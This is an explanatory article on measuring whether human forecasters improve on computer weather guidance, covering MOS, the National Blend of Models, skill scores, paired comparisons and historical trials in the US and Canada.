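# When human reviewers stop adding value over the models they oversee

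## What it means for a reviewer to add value

A human reviewer checks a computer model's output, and may change it, before anyone acts on it. Weather forecasters have worked this way for decades, some doctors now read scans alongside software, and many people check text drafted by a language model. A reviewer can make the output more accurate, leave it about as good as it was, or make it worse, depending as much on the model as on the reviewer. Weather forecasting has the longest measured record of these effects because forecasters edit computer forecasts every day and can soon compare both versions with the actual weather.

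Suppose a forecaster at a local office of the US National Weather Service sees that a computer model predicts a high of 88°F for one town tomorrow. The forecaster expects low cloud to clear slowly and thinks 85°F is more likely. Meteorologists use the term "guidance" for model output that a forecaster sees before deciding. Changing the guidance from 88°F to 85°F is an edit. Tomorrow a thermometer will show which number was closer. One day proves very little about either the forecaster or the model, but a few hundred such days can prove a good deal if they are scored properly.

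The guidance on that screen comes from a product called the National Blend of Models. According to *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026), local offices start from the blend for roughly the first three days of the forecast and make their own edits. For days four to seven, the blend already serves as the national forecast across the contiguous United States, with only minor edits by a central office, the Weather Prediction Center. Forecasters used to do far more by hand. A 2015 training lesson from UCAR, a consortium for atmospheric research, reported that they spent up to four hours in some shifts refining forecast maps. The National Weather Service's long-term aim is for the blend to become the primary forecast (*NBM Webinar Notes*, 2026), which would free forecasters to concentrate on dangerous weather and on the officials who must respond to it.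 Whether anything is lost in this change depends on how much value the edits added.

### How computers forecast the weather

A traditional weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves the physical equations of its motion step by step to produce a forecast. Forecast centres often run a model many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Newer AI models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. NOAA, the parent agency of the National Weather Service, put a suite of these models into operation in December 2025 and reports that they need a fraction of the computing that traditional models need. The blend's inputs now include two AI models.

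Raw model output has habits. A model whose map of the terrain is too coarse to contain a certain valley may run two degrees too warm there on every clear night. Statistical post-processing is the automatic correction of such known errors, using the model's past forecasts and what then happened. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, give the rule that the center used for temperature when they wrote, in 2013:

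new bias = (1 − w) × old bias + w × latest error

The weight w was 2%. Suppose the stored bias is 2 degrees too warm and the latest forecast turned out 5 degrees too warm. The new bias is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 5, or 2.06 degrees, which the software subtracts from the next forecast. One unusual day therefore barely changes the correction, but a persistent error shifts it over a couple of months. The National Blend similarly uses each model's errors from the past 60 to 120 days. For some quantities it also uses quantile mapping, which finds where today's forecast ranks among the model's recent forecasts and replaces it with the value at the same rank in the observed record. In one example from Manikin and Rudack, a forecast wind of 11.2 metres per second becomes 12.47.

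All of this relies on the past, which is sometimes a poor guide. Manikin and Rudack show that the blend can go wrong in the first heat wave of a season, because the correction still reflects errors from late winter and spring and pushes an already hot forecast higher. In July 2026 the National Weather Service (2026) changed the temperature correction to give older days less weight, after the blend had produced anomalous temperatures. Novak and colleagues say more generally that post-processing corrects repeatable errors well but works poorly in unusual weather, for which it has few past examples. A forecaster who knows about the heat-wave problem has a sound reason to edit the forecast.

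A consensus forecast averages several models, which helps because the models err differently. If one is 3 degrees too warm and another 1 degree too cold, their average error is 2 degrees, but the average of their forecasts is only 1 degree off. More elaborate versions weight each model by its past performance. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, describe one used by hurricane forecasters, HCCA, which also corrects its component models' biases. The National Blend is a large-scale consensus. It has over one hundred inputs, according to the National Weather Service's *National Blend of Models*, and for elements such as temperature the weights change from one run to the next as models do better or worse. However, averaging weakens the signal of a major event. If one model in ten forecasts a foot of snow and the others none,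 the plain average is about an inch.

Forecasters usually come in at the end of this chain, but they can also contribute earlier. Novak and colleagues report that forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center first chose how much weight to give each bias-corrected model, then adjusted the resulting temperatures at 448 points, and software spread those adjustments across the map. In the National Blend, forecasters and researchers set the weights by hand for elements such as visibility, which have no reliable record of true values to correct against. Unreviewed output is therefore output that nobody has checked case by case, even though people helped shape it.

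### Error, baseline and skill

The error of a forecast is the difference between what it predicted and what happened. For temperature, the error is measured in degrees. For a hurricane's path, the US National Hurricane Center measures the distance between the forecast position of the storm's centre and its position in the "best track", a record the Center compiles afterwards.

Small errors do not by themselves make a good forecaster, since some weather is easy. Meteorologists therefore compare a forecast's error with that of a baseline, some other forecast of the same events, and they call the percentage improvement skill. Cangialosi and colleagues give the formula:

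skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The center's usual baseline for track forecasts is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the center's official 48-hour forecasts missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average, and CLIPER5 missed by 190.6. The official error was 72.0% smaller, so the forecasters' skill was 72.0%. Skill would be zero if they had only matched CLIPER5, and negative if they had done worse.

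The same season's forecasts of wind strength show why the official error should be divided by the baseline's. At 48 hours, skill rose slightly, from 39.4% over the previous five years to 40.7%, even though the average official error rose from 10.0 knots to 13.7. An unusually large share of the forecasts involved storms that strengthened rapidly, and the baseline's error rose too, from 16.5 knots to 23.1.

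Critics have argued that CLIPER5 is a poor measure of forecast difficulty and that forecasters should be judged against a consensus of models. Cangialosi and colleagues answer with an unpublished study by the center, which found that from 1990 to 2009 CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, though only 23% at 120 hours. That is a fair defence of CLIPER5 as a gauge of how hard a season was, but skill against CLIPER5 does not show what the forecaster contributed, because a forecaster who copied a good model every time would also earn a high score.

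The choice of baseline greatly affects the measured skill of a forecast. In 2025, the center compared its official forecasts with the main models on a set of 135 forecasts. At 48 hours, the official forecasts had a skill of 74% against CLIPER5, 6% against HCCA, and below zero against the model that Google DeepMind introduced that year. The baseline for judging a reviewer has to be the best unreviewed output.

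### The same cases and the same clock

A fair score also needs both versions of every case. On the 135 forecasts in the center's table of models, the official forecasts missed by an average of 49.2 miles. HCCA, an average of models the forecasters could consult, missed by 52.5, so the forecasters did better by 3.3 miles. The center's headline table gives an official average of 53.4 miles, which would make the forecasters look slightly worse than HCCA. But that figure covers 148 forecasts, including 13 left out of the table of models because at least one model was missing. Those 13 were hard, and the average official error on them works out to about 97 miles.

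A paired comparison scores the reviewed and unreviewed versions of the same cases against the same truth. (The hurricane center's term is "homogeneous".) The requirement to use the same truth is easy to neglect. The National Blend, for instance, corrects most of its inputs towards a particular gridded analysis of the weather, so a test against that analysis may make it look better than a test against thermometers would. The 2015 evaluation that UCAR described used both kinds of test.

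Even a paired comparison can mislead when it averages over different kinds of cases. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a World Meteorological Organization working group, warns that pooling cases biases the result towards the most common kind of weather. A forecaster might make forecasts worse on three hundred quiet days and much better on ten days of severe weather, and the yearly average would mainly reflect the quiet days. Scoring the two groups separately avoids this, but there may then be too few severe days to support any conclusion.

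It would be unfair to mark forecasters down for losing to a model run that was not yet available when they issued their forecast. The hurricane center releases the forecast based on noon data (Universal Time) at 3 p.m., but the noon run of the main American global model, the GFS, is not ready until about 4 p.m. The center therefore takes the 6 a.m. run, shifts it so that its noon position matches where the storm actually was, and scores that adjusted version. In UCAR's lesson, evaluators similarly scored both the blend's current run and the one from twelve hours earlier, which was the latest that forecasters could see.

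It is just as easy to overstate what forecasters add, because comparing them with stale guidance credits them for fresher information as well as for judgement. Novak and colleagues compared the Weather Prediction Center's maximum temperature forecasts with two runs of the same post-processed guidance. The forecasters' error was 7–9% lower than that of a run released eight hours before they issued their forecasts, and 4–5% lower than that of the next run, released four hours after they had finished. If both had equally fresh information, the forecasters' advantage would presumably fall between those figures.

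A reviewer's added value is the accuracy of the reviewed output minus the accuracy of the best unreviewed output available at the same time. The timing matters because review takes time, and users have to choose between what is available by a given hour. Novak and colleagues, for example, compared human rainfall forecasts with an automatic forecast built from the same models the forecasters had. The automatic forecast was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline for the first day.

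### Quality and value

Meteorologists also use the word "value" in a narrower sense. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes, quality is the match between the forecast and what happens, and value is the benefit people get by using the forecast in their decisions. Added value as just defined is a difference in quality in Murphy's terms. Novak and colleagues noticed the same conflict in terms and wrote of the "quality added" by forecasters.

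A forecast's quality and its value can differ. JWGFVR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but almost useless. In the opposite case, a model predicts scattered thunderstorms, and storms do break out in the region but not at the spots on the model's map. That forecast would do poorly on most scores, but it could greatly help a forecaster writing a public warning. The makers of the National Blend recently faced a choice of this kind. Their 2026 version forecasts strong winds better, but it tends to slightly overpredict light ones and its typical error overall is somewhat worse. The National Weather Service describes this in its notes as an intentional trade, made to catch events with a higher impact.

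A reviewer may be worth having even when their edits don't improve accuracy. For example, a weather forecaster can explain a forecast to a mayor, or keep it from swinging back and forth with each new model run. Claims about these benefits need their own evidence. They also don't justify edits that make the forecast less accurate, since a forecaster can explain a forecast without changing it.

### When edits help

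The forecaster who changed 88 to 85 improved the forecast if the high turns out below 86.5, the halfway point between the two, and made it worse if the high turns out above that. If the high is 87, the forecaster was right that the guidance was too warm but still made the forecast worse, because the original missed by 1 degree and the edited version misses by 2. An edit in the right direction helps only if the model's error is more than half the size of the edit.

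A similar rule holds on average over many cases. Let e be the model's error, meaning the truth minus the forecast, and let d be the edit. After the edit the remaining error is e − d, and its square is

(e − d)² = e² − 2ed + d²

Write E[ ] for the average over all cases. The mean squared error, a standard measure that counts large misses heavily, was E[e²] before editing, so editing changes it by

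E[d²] − 2E[ed]

The first term is the cost of moving the forecast at all. It grows with the square of the edits, whether or not they were wise. The second term is the gain from moving it in the right direction when the model really was wrong. Edits reduce the error only if the gain exceeds the cost, and that happens when

E[ed] / E[d²] > 1/2

The ratio on the left is the average number of degrees of real model error for each degree of edit, with large edits counting for more. An operator can estimate it from a record of past edits and outcomes. The condition is exact only for squared error. Many weather agencies score the average absolute error instead, and the two measures can give different results near the threshold.

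An example with invented numbers shows what happens as a model improves. Suppose that errors and edits both average zero, and that a forecaster's edits have a typical size (root mean square) of 2 degrees. Suppose also that the edits correlate 0.25 with the model's error, which is a weak but real ability to tell when the model is off. E[ed] is the correlation times the two typical sizes, so with a typical model error of 5 degrees it is 0.25 × 5 × 2 = 2.5. The edits then change the mean squared error by 2² − 2 × 2.5 = −1, lowering it from 25 to 24.

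Now suppose the forecaster edits a better model, with a typical error of 3 degrees, exactly as before. E[ed] falls to 1.5, so the edits change the mean squared error by 4 − 3 = +1, raising it from 9 to 10. The edits now add error because the model improved, not because the reviewer got worse. The reviewer's added value reaches zero at the crossover point, a typical model error of 4 degrees.

| Typical model error (degrees) | E[ed] / E[d²] | Mean squared error, no edits | With full edits | With edits scaled by the ratio |
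|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.625 | 25 | 24 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 9 | 10 | 8.4 |

The last column shows that the forecaster with the better model can still add value. The edits contain information about the model's error, but they are larger than that information justifies. If software multiplied each edit by some number k before applying it, the change in mean squared error would be k²E[d²] − 2kE[ed], which is lowest when k equals the ratio E[ed]/E[d²]. For the 3-degree model, that means scaling each edit by 0.375. A 2-degree edit becomes 0.75 degrees, and the mean squared error falls to about 8.4, better than either the model alone or the forecaster's full edits. The result is a weighted average, with 62.5% of the weight on the model's number and 37.5% on the forecaster's.

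The illustration holds the forecaster's habits fixed, but real habits can change. A forecaster who trusted the new model more might cut the typical edit from 2 degrees to 1.2, which would return the ratio to 0.625. The correlation can also change, and there is reason to expect it to fall, because post-processing first removes the repeatable errors, which an experienced forecaster finds easiest to spot. If the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.2 while the edits stayed at 2 degrees, the crossover point would rise from 4 degrees to 5, and the forecaster would no longer improve even the older model.

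## Local forecasters against statistical guidance, 1970s to 2000s

Model Output Statistics (MOS) was the first automatic product to compete seriously with local forecasters in the United States. Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry of the National Weather Service described the method in 1972. Weather models of that time predicted pressure patterns, winds and perhaps moisture over large areas, and a forecaster had to work out what these meant for the next day's high temperature at the local airport. MOS used regression equations to do this.

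To build an equation, developers collect a model's past forecasts for one place, together with the weather that followed, and find the weights that would have given the smallest squared error. An invented equation for a town's high might be:

high = 20 + 0.8 × model temperature − 0.1 × model humidity

If the model predicts 80°F and 60% humidity, the equation gives 20 + 64 − 6, or 78°F. For rain, developers code each past day as 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters then read the equation's result as the probability of rain.

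Since developers fit the equations to the model's own forecasts, MOS also corrects the model's systematic errors. An older method called "perfect prog" fitted equations to observed weather patterns and then treated the model's forecast as correct. MOS developers choose the weights that minimize squared error, and these weights are small when the model's forecasts are only loosely related to the weather that follows. The prediction then stays close to the average for the place and season, which keeps the average error down but makes the prediction too moderate on many of the most extreme days.

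### Two decades of comparisons

In a 1986 National Weather Service memorandum, Gary Carter and Paul Polger compared local forecasts with central guidance at about 80 stations over 20 years. They scored rain forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the day stays dry and 0.49 if it rains, so lower is better. They then calculated skill relative to a baseline that always forecast the local monthly frequency of rain. The table gives the April to September results for forecasts based on data from midnight Universal Time.

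| Year | Local skill, 12–24 hours ahead | MOS skill, 12–24 hours | Local skill, 36–48 hours | MOS skill, 36–48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 26.9% | 19.8% | 11.2% | 8.5% |
| 1976 | 27.9% | 24.8% | 13.6% | 13.1% |
| 1980 | 28.5% | 26.7% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| 1985 | 31.7% | 29.3% | 19.0% | 18.6% |

At the shortest range, the forecasters' lead shrank from 7.1 points in the first summer of MOS to 2.4 in 1985. At 36–48 hours it had almost disappeared. The forecasters were improving throughout this period, no doubt partly because they could use MOS. The archive also shows a lead of more than ten points in 1969, but that was not a lead over MOS, because human forecasters at a national centre produced the rain guidance until January 1972.

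Some of the local forecasters' lead came from newer observations. They issued their forecasts about ten hours after the observations used in the guidance, and the extra data helps more with today's rain than with tomorrow's. Their lead on temperature was probably smaller than it looked, because for most of the period the guidance predicted the highest and lowest temperatures of the calendar day, while Carter and Polger scored it against daytime highs and night-time lows. If a cold front brought the day's lowest temperature just before midnight, the guidance could predict that low correctly and still be scored as wrong.

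Murphy and Brown reached a similar result in 1984. Forecasters generally beat the guidance on rain and temperature 12–24 hours ahead and roughly equalled it at 36–48 hours, but they did worse on cloud amount at every range. Over the previous decade, the guidance had improved at least as fast as the forecasters had.

The convergence at longer range is not surprising, because temperatures were harder to predict further ahead. *An Update on Trends in Skill of Daily Forecasts of Temperature* reviews forecasts made at the State University of New York at Albany from 1977 to 1982. For low temperatures, the skill of the average of all the forecasters' predictions, measured against climate records, fell from 57% one day ahead to 15% four days ahead.

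By the mid-1990s, forecasters' lead over statistical guidance was also small at short range. Brooks, Fritsch and Doswell (1996), in *The Future of Weather Forecasting*, fitted trend lines to two decades of national scores and found that forecasters' advantage on rain probability had fallen from 4.4 points to 2.4.

### What averaging took over

A forecaster in the 1990s usually had MOS from more than one model, and part of the job was deciding which to believe. Harold Brooks, a researcher at the National Severe Storms Laboratory, thought much of this effort was wasted. He wrote in *Human Forecasters and Technology* (1995) that many forecasters spent much of their time choosing between conflicting guidance without any scientific basis for the choice on a given day.

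Robert Vislocky and Michael Fritsch showed in 1995 that averaging two MOS products gave better forecasts than either product alone. They later entered the 1996–97 National Collegiate Weather Forecasting Contest with a system that combined MOS from two models with other model output and recent surface observations, and it beat 97% of the human entrants. Brooks reports that the meteorologist Lance Bosart had used the national contest to check whether entrants were at a disadvantage when forecasting for cities they didn't know well, and found that living near the forecast city did not improve a forecaster's skill.

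A professional office did slightly better than the average of two MOS products. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, scored 590 forecasts of the daily high at Oklahoma City from 1993 and 1994. The two MOS products missed by an average of 3.35°F and 3.38°F, the mean of their forecasts by 3.04°F, and the local office by 2.80°F. Averaging the products therefore reduced the error by 0.31°F compared with the better one, and the forecasters reduced it by another 0.24°F with the help of observations eight or nine hours newer.

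The size of the gain from averaging depends on how far the two products' errors move together. If both have the same typical error s, and their errors have correlation r, the mean squared error of the average is

s² × (1 + r) / 2

Averaging the two products halves the mean squared error if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and gains nothing if they always err together (r = 1). The Oklahoma City figures imply a correlation of about 0.67, so averaging gives a worthwhile gain even though both products came from the same weather service and often failed on the same days.

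Averaging MOS products takes away much of what a forecaster used to contribute. Suppose one product says 70°F, another says 76°F, and an experienced forecaster settles on 73°F. That edit looks like skill when compared with the first product, and over many such days it would be, but it adds nothing to the average, which is also 73°F. In terms of the ratio E[ed]/E[d²], the average has already removed the part of the model's error that was easiest to detect, so any further edits have to correlate with the error that remains.

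Clifford Mass and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this on a wider scale. In the first stage, *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, compared official forecasts with an average of four MOS products at 30 stations from July to early November 2003. The stations were in the cities where the forecast offices were, so the forecasters knew the area. The official forecasts had an average temperature error of 2.35°F, compared with 2.56°F for the best single MOS product, so the forecasters were clearly adding value over any one product. However, the four-product average had a smaller error than the official forecasts, at 2.29°F.

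The forecasters were slightly better than the average on daytime highs, by 0.06°F on the first day and 0.01°F on the second, but worse on night-time lows, by 0.16°F and 0.17°F. The average was also better on rain in all four forecast periods, though only barely in the first. Over the season, the biases of the official forecasts and of the average rose and fell together, with the forecasters' bias slightly smaller. Baars and colleagues took this as a sign that forecasters relied heavily on MOS and knew something about its seasonal errors.

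In the second stage, *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus...*, Baars and Mass (2005) extended the earlier test from four months of mostly warm weather to a full year at 29 locations. A plain average of three model output statistics (MOS) products matched or beat the official forecasts at nearly all locations, and a weighted average did better still.

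The weights were calculated from each product's past errors to minimise the variance of the combined error. In the simplest case, with two unbiased products whose errors are unrelated, each product's weight is proportional to one over its squared error. If their typical errors are 2 and 3 degrees, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the combined forecast has a typical error of 1.66 degrees, compared with 1.80 for a plain average. This short calculation determined how much to trust each model at a given station, a judgement that had been part of a local forecaster's expertise.

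The idea soon became standard practice. UCAR cited this study and Vislocky and Fritsch's in explaining the case for the National Blend of Models.

### Fourteen forecasts a year

Brooks had by then made a more radical argument about temperature forecasts, which he presented as a personal opinion. He notes in *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting* that in 1993, MOS from one American model was within 5°F of the actual temperature 85% of the time and within 10°F over 98% of the time. Except near freezing, an error of 5°F or less makes almost no difference to most people, given how much temperature varies across a city. A local office forecasts one high and one low each day, or 730 temperatures a year, and perhaps 14 of those forecasts have errors big enough for a person to make a large difference. He thought "shading", or adjusting MOS by a degree or two, was a waste of time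 on the other days.

He then imagined two forecasters. Forecaster A knows when MOS will be exactly right and leaves it alone on those days, but otherwise moves the forecast 1°F in the right direction. Forecaster B changes the forecast only when MOS is going to miss by more than 10°F, and then issues the exact temperature. With the 1993 forecasts, A reduces the root-mean-square error by 17.4% and B by only 11.1%. Yet hardly anyone would notice A's changes, while B's prevent every serious mistake.

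A reduces the total squared error more than B because A improves the forecast on many more days. Reducing a 4-degree error to 3 degrees lowers the squared error from 16 to 9, a gain of 7. Eliminating a 12-degree error gains 144, about as much as 20 of A's small corrections. But A has more than 40 days to improve for each large error that B can eliminate.

The Oklahoma City record supports the arithmetic. If A had worked from the two-product average there, the root-mean-square error would have fallen by about 17%, almost the same as Brooks's figure. A's lead would have been wider in average absolute error, which the National Weather Service required its offices to report, with an improvement of about 30% compared with 8–11% for B.

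Every forecaster sometimes adjusts the guidance in the wrong direction, but even modest success improves the scores. If the guidance misses by 3°F on average, a forecaster who adjusts it by one degree every day lowers the mean squared error if the direction is right about 59% of the time, provided that the chance of being right doesn't depend on the size of the miss. An office that wants good scores therefore has a reason to spend time on edits of little use to the public.

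Small corrections that are of little use to the public can still be useful to others. Brooks and colleagues themselves mention electricity companies for which a forecast error of 2°F could cost tens of thousands of dollars a day. They thought that private forecasters should serve such customers, but the corrections are valuable whoever makes them.

Whether real forecasters resemble B is a harder question. Brooks saw the difficulty, since models tend to fail in complicated weather, when they also give forecasters the least help. At Oklahoma City, the averaged guidance missed by more than 10°F on 12 days, about 2% of the total, in line with his estimate. The local office missed by that much on 8 days. Its advantage was largest on the 30 days when the temperature fell by 18°F or more from the day before, with an average error of 5.13°F against 6.80°F for the averaged guidance. On the 12 days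 when the temperature rose as sharply, the office had almost no advantage.

Brooks and Doswell suggest that the office added significant value on about five days out of 590. When the temperature fell by a moderate 3–17°F, the office did worse than the guidance, with an average error of 3.44°F compared with 3.19°F. Most of that difference came from the office's tendency to forecast about half a degree too warm, which a simple correction would have removed.

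If big misses are this rare, a forecaster responsible for one city seldom gets practice with them. Brooks calculated that someone would have to watch about 35 MOS sites to have an even chance of seeing at least one error above 10°F in a forecast cycle. (The chance that none of the 35 has one is 0.98 to the power 35, or about 49%.) He, Fritsch and Doswell therefore proposed around ten large forecast offices for the whole country, instead of the hundred or so that the Weather Service was planning. Forecasters there would see hard cases often enough to keep the skills that Bosart and others feared they would lose.

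### A ten-week trial in Canada

Forecasters who believe they can improve an automatic product rarely get a formal chance to prove it. Purcell and Carlsen describe one who did, in the autumn of 2004 at the Prairie and Arctic Storm Prediction Centre in Winnipeg.

The centre fully automated its forecasts for days three to five in 2001, mainly because of workload. The earlier record gave little reason to keep meteorologists involved. Over five years, they had reduced the average error in day-three highs by 0.15 degree, to 4.01, and had made forecasts of overnight lows less accurate. Many of the complaints that followed automation came from meteorologists. Managers offered to score, in real time, any changes that staff proposed, but for more than three years nobody formally accepted the offer.

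Dave Carlsen, who had the centre's best verification scores in 2004, finally agreed to try. From 30 September to 15 December he edited SCRIBE's automatic forecasts for five prairie cities. Each day he compared them with an average of forecasts from other models and agencies. Where the two differed enough, for example by three degrees in temperature, he investigated and decided whether to change the forecast. He had an advantage in autumn, because low cloud and precipitation make it the worst season for computer guidance on the prairies.

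The centre also tested a deliberately crude set of rules named VIPER. It made every sky forecast one or two categories cloudier. If the predicted high and low were less than nine degrees apart, it raised the high until the gap was nine degrees. It did not change the lows or the wind, and attempts to adjust precipitation were soon abandoned.

| Forecast element | Carlsen's changes | Share that helped | Effect on SCRIBE's error | VIPER's effect |
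|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 310 | 82% | −57% | −54% |
| Temperature | 102 | 71% | −6% | −18% |
| Precipitation | 75 | 36% | +7% | +1% |
| Wind | 8 | 3 of 8 | slightly worse | none |
| All, weighted | 495 | 72% | −4% | −9% |

Carlsen's edits helped in 72% of cases but reduced the total error by only 4%, less than half of what VIPER achieved. The overall score weighted each element by its importance to the public in a 2002 survey, which ranked precipitation first and cloud last, so his losses on precipitation affected the score much more than his large gains on cloud. Large misses also limited the total reduction. He usually did well on daytime highs by following the average of the other forecasts, but he made large errors when that average was wrong.

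VIPER contained no meteorology, but its rules encoded human knowledge that SCRIBE forecast too much sun and often put its highs too close to its lows. The rules also changed during the trial, though never retroactively, and were expected to need changing for other seasons. Carlsen remarked that his own method would be easy to automate. A trial of one meteorologist over one autumn can't establish what people in general can do, but the centre had picked its best scorer and a favourable season, and nearly all of his success came from correcting known biases.

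### The days that averages hide

Up to 200 forecasters met in Seattle in January 2004 to discuss their future, and *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (2006), by Stuart, Market and colleagues, summarised their views. They replied, reasonably, that average errors in temperature and rain probability probably mask what people contribute. A fair test would separate out the difficult and high-impact days, such as those far from the normal weather for the season. Brooks, a co-author, makes the same point with his two imaginary forecasters.

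There was also a sound physical reason to expect people to do well on some of those days. Jascourt and Bua's *Opportunities for Human Forecasters to Improve Upon Model Forecasts* describes the morning of 6 January 2002, when a weather balloon near Atlanta measured a wind of 100 knots. The main American model's starting winds were wrong by 50 knots over western Georgia. Every member of the ensemble started with similar errors, so averaging could not help, and none predicted the snowstorm that began soon afterwards over Pennsylvania and New York. A forecaster who compared the model with the balloon reading could have seen that the storm system was stronger than predicted and that the snow would reach further north and west.

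Jascourt and Bua trained forecasters to look for such failures and chose their cases to show what was possible. Readers can't tell from these cases how often forecasters catch an error like this one in time, or how often they depart from a model that turns out to be right.

Comparisons from this period gave mixed results on whether forecasters outperformed statistical guidance in unusual weather. On days when the temperature changed by at least 10°F, Baars and colleagues found that the averaged guidance had a smaller error than the forecasters, 3.48°F against 3.64°F. In the full-year study, however, Baars and Mass found that people did best relative to MOS on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal. The Canadian trial suggests why lead time matters. At three to five days, a small error in a storm's speed can shift its predicted arrival by a day, and Purcell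 and Carlsen found that forecasts of uncommon events failed too often regardless of the method.

Brooks suggested scoring forecasters first on whether they can identify the days when they could add value, and then on how well they do on those days. The closest thing to such a test is Brooks and Doswell's list of the 26 days on which the Oklahoma City office departed from the averaged guidance by more than 5°F. The office was closer on 15 of them and the guidance on 11. Over all 26 days, the ratio E[ed]/E[d²] is 0.68, well above the 0.5 at which edits begin to improve on the guidance. But much of the benefit came from two days in February 1994. On one of them, the guidance forecast a high 2°F warmer than the day before, the office forecast one 9°F colder, and the actual high was 18°F colder. Without those two days the ratio falls to 0.51, which means the office's largest edits barely improved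 on the guidance.

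## Rain and temperature forecasts at the US Weather Prediction Center

Brooks, Fritsch and Doswell wanted a few big offices in place of many small ones because a forecaster who covers one city seldom sees a large model error. The Weather Prediction Center in College Park, Maryland, already worked on a national scale, so its forecasters had far more chances to see unusual weather. They could also consult a large share of the world's models. If skilled people could improve on computer guidance anywhere, they should have been able to do it there. In 2014, Novak and colleagues, who all worked at the center, published a long record of its forecasts. The forecasters clearly beat some of the guidance, tied with some and lost to the rest, depending mostly on how good the guidance was.

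### Scoring an inch of rain

The center's forecasters predicted rainfall for each six-hour period of the next three days. They relied on observations for the first 6–12 hours, and beyond 36 hours they worked almost entirely from their own blends of the models. They drew lines of equal rainfall on a map by hand, and software converted the drawing into a grid of squares 32 kilometres across. The center's staff also produced the rainfall record used to check the forecasts, which an analyst prepared from rain gauges and radar. Checking against a second rainfall analysis gave much the same differences between forecasters and models.

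The main measure was the threat score, and the center reports one version of it to Congress, for an inch or more of rain on the first day. Each square on the map can turn out in one of four ways, which Sukovich (2013) lists as a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. The threat score leaves out the correct rejections:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose a forecaster predicts an inch or more of rain on 10 squares, it falls on 12, and 6 squares are in both groups. That makes 6 hits, 4 false alarms and 6 misses, for a threat score of 6/(6 + 4 + 6), or 0.375. Because heavy rain is rare, a forecaster who never predicted an inch would be right about most squares on most days but would have a threat score of zero.

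Near misses score badly on this measure. If a forecaster draws a rain area of the right size and shape but too far east, the wet squares left out to the west count as misses and the dry squares included to the east count as false alarms. The Weather Prediction Center describes this double penalty in its notes on newer methods. The score also depends on how large an area the forecaster draws. In the example, widening the area to 16 squares might catch 9 of the 12 wet ones and raise the score to 9/19, or 0.47, even though 7 of the 16 squares would be false alarms.

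Novak and colleagues therefore calculated a second version of the score for 2011 and 2012. It assigns the largest observed rainfall amount to the wettest square in each forecast, the second largest to the second wettest square, and so on. Every forecast then contains the right amount of heavy rain, so only its placement affects the score.

### The same rain forecasts against better guidance

Over about two decades, the forecasters' day-one scores for an inch of rain were 20–40% higher than those of two American models, the GFS and the regional North American Mesoscale model. The GFS scored 0.25 in 2012. If the forecast and observed rain areas were equally large, that score would mean that 40% of the forecast area was in the right place, and a score 30% higher would mean that 49% was.

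The GFS had scored only 0.14 in 1993, so the forecasters kept their lead while the model improved a great deal. At its long-term rate of progress, the GFS would have needed about 13 years to reach their 2012 score. An earlier study put the gap at 14 years in 2001. The forecasters could stay ahead because they used the models, and Novak and colleagues attribute the long rise in the center's scores directly to better models. The forecasters' yearly scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the GFS, although some of that must come from rain being easier to predict in some years.

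The model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was much harder to beat. The forecasters led it by 5–15% from 2008 to 2012. The model tended to forecast too little heavy rain, but this bias does not explain the whole lead. The forecasters were still significantly ahead in 2011 and 2012 on a version of the score that removes its effect.

The strongest competitor was an automatic forecast that combined the models the forecasters were consulting. At each point it takes two averages, one of a few detailed models and one of a much larger set, and mixes them according to how much the models disagree:

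rain = w × (average of the large set) + (1 − w) × (average of the detailed models)

The weight w on the large set's average is the relative disagreement at that point divided by the largest on the map. If the large set averages 0.8 inches and the detailed models average 1.4, a w of 0.25 gives 1.25 inches and a w of 0.9 gives 0.86. The map therefore keeps more detail where the models agree and is smoother where they don't. Further steps adjust for mountains and correct the amounts, because averages tend to contain too little heavy rain. Staff retuned the correction about every six weeks, so human knowledge went into the method, but nobody edited individual days' maps.

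The forecasters did not beat this product. In 2012 the two had statistically similar scores for forecasts of an inch of rain on both day one and day three. One year is too short to rule out a small difference in either direction, but a lead of 20–40% would have been hard to miss.

Forecasters often argue that people do best on dangerous weather and at short range. The center's record in forecasting three inches of rain in a day partly supports this. On day one, its forecasters were significantly better than the European model in both 2011 and 2012, and better than the GFS in 2012. But they were no better than the corrected ensemble, and by day three they had no significant lead over any of the competitive guidance. For an inch of rain, their percentage lead over the GFS was about as large on day three as on day one.

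### Daytime highs three to seven days ahead

The forecasters also beat MOS on maximum temperature, by 4–5% even against a run released after their forecasts. MOS would have needed about five more years of improvement to catch up. The forecasters' lead had shrunk over three decades, partly because in 1998 the center began scoring them against modern MOS instead of an older, weaker statistical product. The lead recovered to about 5% in the last seven years of the record. Novak and colleagues suggest this was because forecasters could choose weights for each model on screen from 2004 and had reliable access to the European model by 2008.

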